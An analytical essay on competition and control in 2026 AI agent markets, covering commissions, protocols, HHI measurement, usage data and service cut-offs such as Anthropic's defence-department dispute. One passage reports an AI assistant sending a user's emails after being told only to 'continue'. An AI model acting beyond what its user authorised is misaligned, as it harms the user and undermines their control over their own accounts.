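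The more information users store with a service, the harder it becomes to leave. In October 2026, OpenAI's release notes, *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), announced that free users in the United States could link their financial accounts to ChatGPT and that shoppers could save favourite clothes for later. Both features are useful, but users who switch to another service would have to link their accounts and save their favourites again.

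Now suppose ten identical couriers depend on one assistant. Each delivery costs a courier $9, and competition has pushed the price down to $10, which leaves $1 towards rent and other overheads. The assistant's operator then takes a commission of 20 per cent of the price. At $10, a courier would receive $8 and lose money on every trip, so all ten raise their prices to $12.50, which gives them $10 after commission. The operator takes $2.50 and the courier keeps $1, as before. If each courier still makes 100,000 deliveries a year, the ten keep $1 million between them and the operator collects $2.5 million.

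Competition among the couriers doesn't protect them, because if one refuses to pay, the other nine take its orders. All ten could refuse together, since an assistant with no couriers is useless for sending parcels, but each would gain by paying while the others refused, and competition law usually forbids such agreements between rivals. The operator might take still more by auctioning the first place in its results. An order that earns 10 cents is better than no order, so couriers might bid 90 cents of their remaining dollar. But they couldn't pay the rent for long on 10 cents an order, so an operator that wants couriers next year has some reason to take less.

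Customers' alternatives limit the commission. Anyone who thinks the assistant saves them less than $2.50 of effort can order from a courier's website for $10. The operator can remove this cheaper option with a contract that forbids couriers to charge less elsewhere, a term some hotel-booking sites have used.

### Who runs the layer in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since the middle of the year, according to *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026). Use was already concentrated before most of these products came out. In May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had over 84 per cent of the world's AI agent sector, according to Sensor Tower data cited by the French competition authority and reported in PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*.

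ChatGPT is also becoming a store for other companies' software. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) invites developers to launch their products directly to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes full apps that run inside ChatGPT, a directory of them, and automatic recommendations during conversations. 張 (2026) notes in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* that OpenAI announced no billing or revenue-sharing system for these apps. A developer who builds one now therefore doesn't know what commission it may eventually pay. The developer may also have to compete with OpenAI, which introduced its own tools for documents, slides and spreadsheets at DevDay. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* warns about this situation, in which a supplier competes with the companies that depend on it and can cut them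 off.

On a phone, an assistant can read the screen or press buttons in other apps only if the operating system allows it, so the company that controls the operating system also has power over the assistant. On Android, that company is Google. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open eleven Android features to rival assistants. Bologa (2026) explains in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* that six of them, including access to the microphone, camera and screen, must be open to any app. Google may require certification for the other five, such as operating apps through simulated taps. Google has appealed, and its draft terms are due in February 2027.

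Google's security objections may be partly justified. Bologa cites a researcher who reported that ChatGPT sent emails from their account after being told only to "continue". An extra warning at the permission step could therefore be a sensible precaution or a way to slow down a rival, and the screen would look the same either way. Bologa suggests putting the platform's own assistant through the same tests, which seems the best way to tell.

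At work, the employer usually chooses the assistant, so an employee who dislikes it can't switch. OpenAI sells companies specialised dots for accounting, marketing and legal work, which can connect to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that OpenAI also runs a Marketplace where customers can spend money they have already committed to OpenAI on software from 32 partners. Suppose a company has committed $1 million for the year, will use only $900,000 and would forfeit the rest. It can buy a partner's $50,000 design program at no extra cost. A rival outside the Marketplace has to persuade the company to spend another $50,000, and may lose the sale even though nobody has barred it from selling to the company.

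Model routers operate one level down, between an application and the models. A router sends each request to one of several models according to price, speed or quality. Independent companies such as OpenRouter resell many developers' models through one account and charge a small percentage fee. Model developers also run routers, but usually for their own models. The router OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025 chose between faster and slower OpenAI models, so it did not help customers switch to another company's models.

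### What the open protocols cover

If six assistants each needed a custom connection to each of ten couriers, engineers would have to build sixty connections. With a shared protocol, each company builds only its own side, so sixteen implementations are enough. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* lists the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, as one of the two most widely used protocols for agents. Under MCP, a service publishes a list of its tools, such as "get a quote" and "book a pickup", describing each tool and the information it needs. The assistant's model reads the list and picks a tool, and the two sides exchange the request and result in an agreed format.

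Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol that lets one agent hand work to another. Each agent publishes a "card" listing its skills and address. Another agent can then give it a task, follow its progress and collect the result without seeing how it works inside. Miller and Drexler proposed a similar arrangement for software modules in 1988, but theirs included prices and A2A does not.

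The companies that invented A2A and MCP have both given up formal control of them. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Large AI and cloud companies have a lot of influence over both protocols, but the specifications are public, so it would be hard for one company to stop others from using them.

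The protocols leave most of the steps in the table to the operator. Ten couriers can publish identical MCP tools, but MCP doesn't determine which one the assistant should pick or require it to connect to all ten. MCP can carry a user's permission to log in to a service, but it doesn't make an account with one assistant valid at another. Payment needs separate protocols, and Google and OpenAI have each backed one. Neither MCP nor A2A requires an operator to let users take their memory with them. The protocols make it easy for a new courier to connect and would help a new assistant reach services quickly, but they do little for a courier that a popular assistant doesn't use.

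### Shops that turn agents away

In the best-documented case of exclusion, a shop tried to keep out an assistant, rather than the reverse. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop for users. Its public dispute with Amazon began in November 2025. In March 2026 a judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems, finding "strong evidence" that it had broken computer-crime laws. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) records Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and upselling. That motive is plausible, since advertisements have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable item.

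The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out in August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions about where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the help of a tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place in September.

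The victory is narrow. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* points out that the court interpreted only the word "access" in these laws, on the facts before it, and left other kinds of liability open. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. The reasoning also may not protect every agent. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, so a machine that OpenAI runs may be the one contacting the shop.

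Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that other shops and service providers also ban agents. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, because in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) it asks websites to check that they aren't blocking agents by accident. These bans are evidence that some services have the power to refuse an assistant. But Amazon has its own customers, who will come to it anyway, while a courier that is one of ten interchangeable ones has no such customers to rely on.

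### The Open Markets Institute's warning

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report on agents, in November 2026. According to a summary by Colville, who works at the institute, the report argues that AI companies want one personal assistant to replace dozens of apps and websites, so that people shop, book holidays, read news and deal with government through it. If one or a few companies dominate, they could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers, and use personal data to set each customer's price. They could also influence what people learn about politics.

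Colville expects the existing technology giants to have an advantage because they can connect an assistant to products people already use. A chart with the article lists 29 Google products around its assistant Gemini, including Android, Chrome, Gmail and Maps, and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt (2025) similarly predicted, before most of these agents existed, that the first successful ones would belong to platform companies, partly because users find a familiar company convenient and partly because platforms can buy newcomers or hinder them.

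This evidence shows more about companies' opportunities to favor their own services than about what they have done. A list of 29 products shows how many ways Google has to promote Gemini, but not how many users or merchants have lost out because of them. Apple fits the theory poorly, because it controls the iPhone but, as Colville says, is still struggling to make its assistant Siri workable. OpenAI reached its enormous audience without owning a phone or an operating system.

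### Whether users can simply switch

Anyone who dislikes an assistant can install another in a few minutes, and Colville accepts that the risks are lower where users can switch easily. Operators also can't make people buy through them. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI has also published the code of the framework behind dots, so a newcomer doesn't have to write its orchestration software from scratch.

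Installing a new assistant is the quick part of switching. To test the reply that users can easily switch, an assessor could ask twenty regular users to move to a rival assistant and time how long it takes before their usual weekly tasks work as well as they did. The users would have to reconnect accounts, re-enter card details, grant permissions and correct the new assistant's guesses about their preferences. The reply is strong if this takes an hour, and weak if people are still copying things across after a month or give up and go back.

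Even very easy switching would mostly protect users and would help couriers much less. Suppose three assistants each have a third of users, anybody can switch in a minute, and all three charge couriers a 20 per cent commission. A courier can reach each person only through the assistant that person is using that day, so it has to pay all three to reach everyone. The commission is also hard for users to see because it is included in the delivery price. Someone who orders forty deliveries a year pays $100 in commissions without receiving a bill for them, and saves nothing by switching if couriers charge the same price on every assistant. Competition for users may lead the operators to use the commissions to lower subscription prices, which helps subscribers but doesn't increase what couriers keep.

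Couriers would gain more if people regularly asked two assistants for the same job, or asked for a courier by name. An assessor should therefore find out what share of users place orders through more than one assistant in the same month. That share is a better measure of the operators' power over services than the number of people who have ever switched assistants.

Routers make models more interchangeable, so a company that uses one can more easily refuse a model developer's terms. But they don't reduce a company's dependence on the assistant that connects it to customers. The courier could switch the model behind its own software overnight and still have to reach its customers through the same assistant, at the same commission. A router's operator also chooses among competing suppliers and charges for it, so if most applications came to use one router, model developers would depend on that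 router as couriers depend on the assistant.

A more hopeful possibility is that agents will weaken companies that already control access to customers. KGI's *Agentic Information Future*, a research programme at Georgetown University, raises the possibility that agents will seriously disrupt or replace search and social media as gatekeepers for information. An agent that checked every courier's website and ignored the advertisements would help small couriers that can't afford to advertise. That benefit will last only if the agent's operator makes its money from users rather than couriers. Some people already run agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers, where no operator collects a commission, and the Comet ruling helps agents of this kind most. These agents still have to get past any technical barriers a shop puts up, and most people will probably find the assistant on their phone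 easier to use.

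## Measuring concentration of control rather than use

A customer can choose among ten couriers and still have to reach all of them through one assistant. Counting the couriers measures concentration of use, which is how unevenly customers, tokens, visits or revenue are spread across the services people see. Concentration of control is how few parties, including the suppliers behind the services, can change, price, degrade or stop those services. Competition authorities usually apply their standard index of concentration to firms that sell competing products, but an assessor can also apply it to the suppliers those firms share.

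### The index and its threshold

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with only one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40 per cent of the market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 per cent each add only 400 in total.

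American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. A merger of firms with shares of a and b per cent raises the score by 2ab. If the score rises by more than 100, and either the market ends up above 1,800 or the merged firm has over 30 per cent of it, the authorities presume that the merger may substantially lessen competition unless the companies show otherwise.

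The threshold is a judgement about risk, and the authorities have changed it twice. It was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it to 2,500. The 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market of five equal firms was therefore highly concentrated in 2009 but not in 2015, and is again today. The law firm Reed Smith reported in February 2025 that the new heads of both American agencies would keep the 2023 guidelines.

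### Ten services, three models and two clouds

Suppose ten note-taking services each have a tenth of the market. The score is 1,000, and if two of them merged it would rise to 1,200, still well below the threshold. But six run on model A, three on model B and one on model C. Models A and C run on the same cloud, model B runs on another, and both clouds use chips from a single designer.

| Layer | Shares of service volume | HHI | Number of equal firms with the same score |
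|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Ten with 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Models | 60%, 30%, 10% | 4,600 | 2.2 |
| Clouds | 70%, 30% | 5,800 | 1.7 |
| Chip designers | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

The last column is 10,000 divided by the score. A customer who sees ten brands has, in effect, little more than two models to choose from.

Sharing a supplier raises the score by as much as a merger would. When A and C use the same cloud, the score rises by 2 × 60 × 10, or 1,200, even though their developers are unrelated. If each company depends on only one supplier, the score cannot fall from one layer to the next.

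Concentration can fall from one layer to the next when a company uses several suppliers. If model A ran evenly on three clouds, and B and C each ran on a different one of those clouds, the clouds could have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the volume. Their score would be 3,800, lower than the models' score. Claude is a similar case, since it runs on several companies' machines. An assessor therefore has to measure every layer rather than assume that the lowest is the most concentrated.

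### Adjusting for volume and for what can move

The assessor should measure how much work depends on each supplier, because counting services can be misleading when their sizes differ. Suppose the single service on model C handled as much work as the other nine put together. Model C would then have 50 per cent of the work, A would have 33 per cent and B 17 per cent. The score would fall to about 3,900, but C, which came last in a count of services, would now be the most important model.

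The next adjustment removes work that could move to another supplier within a set time, say 30 days. In the original example, suppose two of the six services on model A have tested B as a backup and could switch within a month. Their 20 per cent of the volume no longer counts as A's, so the dependent shares become 40, 30 and 10 per cent, and the score falls from 4,600 to 2,600. If B has enough idle machines for only one of the two, the score falls only to 3,500. These adjusted scores are useful for comparing layers, but an assessor shouldn't compare them with the 1,800 threshold, which assumes shares that add up to 100 per cent.

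The choice of spare affects the cloud score. If the two services would move to B, which runs on the other cloud, the cloud score also falls, from 5,800 to 3,400. If they would move to C, it stays at 5,800.

The result depends heavily on the time limit, since almost nothing can move in an hour and most things can in three years. It's better to report scores for a day, a month and a year than to argue about which is right. Deciding what can move also takes technical evidence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open-weight models could do tasks of up to about eight hours as well as closed ones, and would take about four more months to manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's. An assessor could start by sorting a service's tasks by length and counting only the shorter ones as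 movable to a downloaded model.

### Tracing control through stakes

Firms with a common owner should count as one. If the developer of model B buys the developer of C, the model score rises by 2 × 30 × 10, from 4,600 to 5,200. But most links between AI companies are partial, so the assessor has to decide how much weight to give a partial stake.

Research on ownership networks distinguishes control of a company from a claim on its profits. Suppose a holding company owns 60 per cent of a cloud company, which owns 60 per cent of a model developer. The holding company has a claim on 36 per cent of the developer's profits (0.6 × 0.6). However, it can outvote everyone else at the cloud company, which can outvote everyone else at the developer. A measure of control should therefore attribute all of the developer's volume to the holding company.

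Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston applied this approach on a large scale in *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), which traced shareholdings among some 43,000 transnational corporations. They tried several rules for turning shares into control. One gave each holder control in proportion to its shares, another gave everything to a majority owner, and a third weighed each holder against the size of the others. They found that 737 shareholders could control about 80 per cent of the corporations' value, and that a closely connected core of 147 companies held about 40 per cent. Most of these were financial firms, many of which hold shares on behalf of clients. The findings are good evidence about who could exercise control, but they don't establish that these firms act together or try to run the companies whose shares they hold.

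A stake without control can still weaken competition, because a company has less reason to take customers from a rival whose profits it shares. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop worked out how to add this to the HHI. If a firm with share a passively owns a fraction f of a rival with share b, the score rises by f × a × b. If B's developer held 12 per cent of C's developer, the most that Amazon may own of Anthropic, the model score would rise by only 36 points, compared with 600 for a full purchase.

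Neither calculation accounts well for a supplier that invests in its own customers. In testimony on the semiconductor industry, Ramzanali calls this circular financing and connects it with Nvidia's position in AI chips. If a chip company takes a stake in a model developer, the developer may find it harder to buy chips elsewhere, but the model score stays the same because the stake does not make the chip company a model developer. The assessor should list such links, including loans, leases and guarantees, beside the score rather than adjust the score for them.

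### Removing one party

A simpler test is to estimate what share of service volume would stop if one party withdrew. In the example, 60 per cent would stop if model A's developer withdrew, and 70 per cent would stop if the larger cloud provider did. These figures are easier to interpret than a score of 4,600 or 5,800, and they show which company to worry about.

The test also detects dependence that the index misses. Suppose the owner of the larger cloud buys the developer of model B. The three models still have separate developers and the two clouds still have separate owners, so the scores stay at 4,600 and 5,800. But the owner can now stop A and C through the cloud and B directly, so the removal figure rises from 70 to 100 per cent.

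Two services might each divide their volume evenly between models A and B. One needs A to transcribe a conversation and B to summarise it, while the other can do everything with either model. A and B have the same shares of use in both services, but if A withdraws, the first service stops and the second carries on. When many services need more than one supplier, the removal figures for all suppliers can add up to far more than 100 per cent, because several companies can each have the power to stop the same service.

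The effect of a withdrawal also changes over time. With the two tested spares, a withdrawal by A's developer stops 60 per cent of volume on the first day and 40 per cent after a month, provided B has room. If the chip designer withdraws, hardly anything stops in the first week, because the installed machines keep running. The disruption comes later, when companies need to add or replace machines. A score of 10,000 for chip designers therefore overstates their immediate power.

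The test leaves out price rises and poorer service, which a supplier can impose without withdrawing. Volume is also only a rough guide to importance, because a supplier whose models handle 5 per cent of requests could matter a great deal if those requests come from emergency rooms.

### What the usage data measure

To apply any of this to real companies, an assessor needs figures for volume. The available ones are plentiful, recent and difficult to reconcile.

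One advantage of measuring revenue is that companies track it carefully. Enterprise spending on AI reached $177 billion in 2026, more than four times the previous year's figure, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo invests in Anthropic. Adding up revenue across layers counts the same money more than once. If a clinic pays $100 for a note-taking service, which pays $40 to a model developer, which pays $20 to a cloud company, the three sellers together report $160 of revenue from a $100 purchase. Revenue also leaves out free use and models that a company runs for its own products.

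Token counts are a closer measure of the work that models do. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway that passes requests to many developers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 per cent of the gateway's tokens in June 2026, up from 11 per cent in April, but accounted for less than 4 per cent of the spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August their shares had risen to 56 per cent of the tokens and 14 per cent of the spending.

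Whether a market looks concentrated can depend on whether it is measured by tokens or spending. In July, Vercel recorded 65.1 per cent of spending on its gateway but only 30 per cent of tokens going to Anthropic, whose average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. Anthropic's share of spending alone adds about 4,240 points to the HHI, compared with 900 for its share of tokens. The spending figure is enough to make the gateway highly concentrated whatever the other developers' shares are. Both measures are valid, but spending is probably the better guide to which work customers would find hardest to move, since few people pay four times the price for something they could easily replace.

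The choice of gateway matters as much. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put open-weight models at 69.1 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter handled for named models in one week in the middle of the year, more than twice their share at Vercel in June. The difference more likely reflects who uses each gateway than Tunguz's interests as a venture investor. Gateway data also leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer or cloud company, and gateway customers have chosen a product that makes switching easy. The Databricks AI Index, which covers thousands of businesses, calculates spending from list prices, so it leaves out any discounts.

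Downloads are the usual measure for open-weight models, and the shares have changed quickly. *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures for late 2025, when Meta had 23.2 per cent of downloads of all but the smallest models and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had 20 per cent. Another 15.6 per cent went to versions that individuals had compressed and repackaged. By October 2026 Qwen had about half of language-model downloads, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026). That site is run by software, so I would want to see the original counts before relying on its figure.

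Download counts don't reliably measure use, because a download may lead to millions of answers or none, and an automated testing system can download the same model every night. More importantly, a share of downloads is weak evidence of control. Alibaba could account for half of all downloads and still be unable to immediately withdraw any of the copies that customers already run. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies partly on figures from start-ups that run these models for customers, and has not seen any hyperscaler break down its usage by type of model.

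Visits and user numbers show where people go for answers. Sensor Tower estimated that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held over 84 per cent of the AI agent sector, which is enough to set a lower limit on the HHI. The index is lowest when the three firms have equal shares, and three shares of 28 per cent already give 2,352. But a visit may involve one question or a whole day's work, and website traffic misses models that run inside other companies' software. Combining weekly users of one assistant with monthly users of another makes the shares even less reliable.

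Surveys can collect information that traffic data doesn't include. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of business leaders to help judge whether generative AI markets would remain competitive. Most surveys cover which products a company uses, which is easy to report but only slightly relevant to control. A more useful question would be what share of the company's work would still be running a week after its main supplier withdrew. Many managers would have to guess, so their answers would need checking against actual trials.

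### Why these figures do not add up to a market share

In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the law professor Stefan Thomas examines turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic as possible bases for market shares. Calculating a share requires data that cover the whole market in a common unit, and Thomas argues that such data are hard to obtain because AI models are supplied in many ways.

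An invented example shows how badly converting downloads into tokens can go wrong. One developer sells 9 trillion tokens a month, and another gives away a model that people download a million times. If each copy processes a million tokens a month, the second developer accounts for 10 per cent of the total. If each copy processes a billion, it accounts for 99 per cent. Nobody knows the real average, because the copies run on other people's machines.

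Competition lawyers normally define a market, calculate the shares and then judge whether anyone has power. Thomas argues that when the shares can't be calculated properly, these steps merge into a single analysis of how competition works. He thinks this needs more empirical research, especially surveys. The removal test fits this approach fairly well, since it tests directly for an effect. It also needs less data, because an assessor can apply it to one hospital or one industry without knowing the size of the whole market.

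Even accurate market shares might mean little if customers can leave easily. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that digital market shares can change abruptly when products are free, switching costs are low or customers use several suppliers. He cites TikTok in social media, and Grok and DeepSeek in AI. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue* (*Network Law Review*), add that products change every few months, so this year's share may be a poor guide to next year's.

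This is a good objection to reading too much into a developer's share of tokens, but it applies less to chips and data centres, where a customer may have to wait years for an alternative. Hovenkamp considers the margin between price and cost a better measure of power in principle, but hard to use for digital products, because another unit costs little or nothing and there is no workable way to include development costs. The first difficulty is smaller for AI than for most software, because developers spend a large part of their revenue on running models for customers, as the estimates for Anthropic showed.

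Some of the evidence of switching is also weaker than it looks. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports Vercel data in which AI models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. But a customer who replaces one Claude model with the next still has the same supplier. Up to July, Anthropic had received more than 60 per cent of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month measured. That included June, when export controls made its Claude Fable 5 unavailable for about three weeks. Customers could evidently do without that model, but many probably turned to another from Anthropic, so the episode is weak evidence on whether they could do without the company.

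### Aoki's dashboard

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki of the Japan Fair Trade Commission proposes a dashboard of six indicators: market power, entry and growth of new firms, innovation, mobility (how often firms' positions change), switching, and access to strategic inputs. The importance of each indicator varies between technologies and over time.

Entry and mobility mostly describe use. Entry would improve if ten new note-taking services launched, and mobility would improve if the market leader changed every month, even if every service ran on model A. Switching and access to inputs reflect control much more closely, and the removal test could provide figures for both.

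Averaging the indicators can hide a supplier's control over a market. If a market scores 9 out of 10 on five of the indicators and 1 on access to inputs, the equally weighted average is 7.7, which looks healthy even though one supplier may be able to stop the whole market. Aoki's changing weights could reduce this problem if somebody knew in advance which input would matter. Otherwise, it seems safer to report the indicators separately and investigate the lowest.

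### The CCIA study

The most favourable recent assessment of competition is CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), published in November. The consultancy RBB Economics prepared it for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology and communications firms. It finds the evidence consistent with effective competition and recommends vigilance over broad regulation in advance. Many technology firms would benefit if governments took that advice, which is a reason to check the findings but not to dismiss them. CCIA (2026) highlights the following results.

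| Finding | What it concerns | What an assessor of control would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of performance at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years | Price of use | Whether customers could refuse a later price rise |
| The lead on a coding leaderboard changed 13 times in 22 months | Quality of competing products | How many firms shared the lead |
| Start-ups took about 63% of application revenue in 2025, up from 36% | Use of applications | Whose models and machines the start-ups need |
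| 78% of companies use at least two model families, and 59% use three or more | Use, with some bearing on control | Whether one model could take over another's work |
| The three largest American developers' share of one gateway fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026 | Use of models | Whether the new leaders depend on the same suppliers |
| American private AI investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025, with 1,953 newly funded companies | Entry | Who supplies the newcomers, and who owns them |

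Some of these are impressive, particularly the change in gateway shares, because a cartel or a settled monopoly would be unlikely to lose 43 percentage points in a year. But Anthropic alone still had 32 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in June 2026, so the change may be much smaller elsewhere. The leaderboard result could come from two firms repeatedly overtaking each other. CCIA gives a price for GPT-4-level performance in late 2022, several months before OpenAI released GPT-4, although a better starting date would probably still show a very large fall in price.

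The finding on model families comes closest to measuring control. A company that already pays two developers has accounts, contracts and some experience with both, so it should be able to switch between them faster. But it may use one model only for code and the other only for images, and then losing either would stop that part of its work. An assessor could settle the question by asking the 78 per cent whether they have tested one model on the other's tasks.

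None of the six results measures how much service would stop if a particular company withdrew. CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026), which announced an earlier RBB study of the Asia-Pacific region, lists models, deployment platforms and applications as its subjects, but not chips. By contrast, *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) concludes that computing power remains the most significant bottleneck, though it also describes a dramatic increase in the use of efficient open models.

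The two assessments are compatible, because competition among models can be fierce while most developers rely on the same few suppliers of computing.

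## Testing who can refuse, cut off or command a service

Suppose 60 per cent of a hospital's AI services would stop if one developer withdrew. The hospital also needs to know who could order a withdrawal, how quickly it would take effect and whether anyone could reverse it. The developer needs to know the same about its cloud and chip suppliers, and a government may be able to give orders to all of them. An assessor can ask about the same five things in each relationship.

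| | A user facing its provider | A provider facing its own supplier | Either of them facing a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | How much warning does the contract promise, and does it allow immediate suspension? | When does the lease end, and what lets the supplier end it early? | Can an order take effect before anyone has a chance to reply? |
| Substitute | Which tested service could take over, and does it have room? | Who else could supply the same amount of computing, and when? | Is there a supplier or customer outside that state's reach? |
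| Legal remedy | Could a court restore the service within days, or only award money later? | Does the contract limit what the supplier would owe? | Which court can review the order, and does the order stay in force meanwhile? |
| Cost of leaving | What would it cost to move records, retest and retrain staff? | What would the provider still owe, and how much software would it have to rewrite? | Which contracts or markets would the company lose? |
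| Who bears it | The organisation, or patients who had no part in the choice? | The provider, or its customers? | The company and its investors, or the public? |

A notice period matters mainly in relation to how long it takes to move to another service. If the hospital's contract gives 30 days' notice and a move takes 90, the hospital spends 60 days without the service. At $50,000 a day in overtime and cancelled appointments, it loses $3 million, so it would probably give in to a demand for anything less. Software contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees, so if the hospital pays $200,000 a year, a successful lawsuit would recover only a fifteenth of its loss. Shortening the move to 30 days would help it far more.

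### Cut-offs in 2025

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and Teams, its chat and meeting software, at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara four days earlier. Nayara argued that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off. It moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

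The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself, but that autumn the court was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

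Microsoft acted on its own policy in September by disabling some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Seven weeks earlier, The Guardian and two partner publications had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to The Guardian, the military moved the recordings within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon. The customer had plenty of warning and another supplier, so the refusal probably did little to disrupt its work.

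The same month, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese groups from its services, wherever they operate, though no government had ordered it to. Governments did prompt the other two cut-offs, so an assessor who read only Microsoft's contracts would have missed the most likely reason for losing the service.

Public examples of a cloud company cutting off a leading AI developer are hard to find, probably because both would lose so much, as Microsoft would if it cut off OpenAI. Long contracts also protect the developer while they last, but they make it harder to leave. In February 2026, a US government order briefly threatened to break several of these relationships at once.

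### Anthropic and the US defence department

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed, mostly uncontested account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but it could enforce them only by contract. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

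In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, then ordered a similar clause into all its AI contracts. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The court pointed out that he was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

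Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave some, including the defence department, six months to do so. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March the health department told staff to identify possible alternatives, so it apparently had no tested substitute.

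Hegseth went further and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the ban, read literally, would have required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic. A state can therefore pressure a developer through its suppliers, even if those suppliers have no quarrel with the developer.

The court suspended these measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. It also accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

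But Hegseth had made a second designation, under a 2018 law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review it. In April that court declined to suspend the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and in September it upheld it by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without any bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic could not access an installed model but shaped each new version through training, and that the department could not use old versions for ever. People who download open-weight models are in much the same position as the department.

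Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government.

The department's worry was understandable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The hospital has the same worry about its provider, on a smaller scale. But ending the contract would have addressed the department's worry, and the ban on unrelated business with every contractor went much further.

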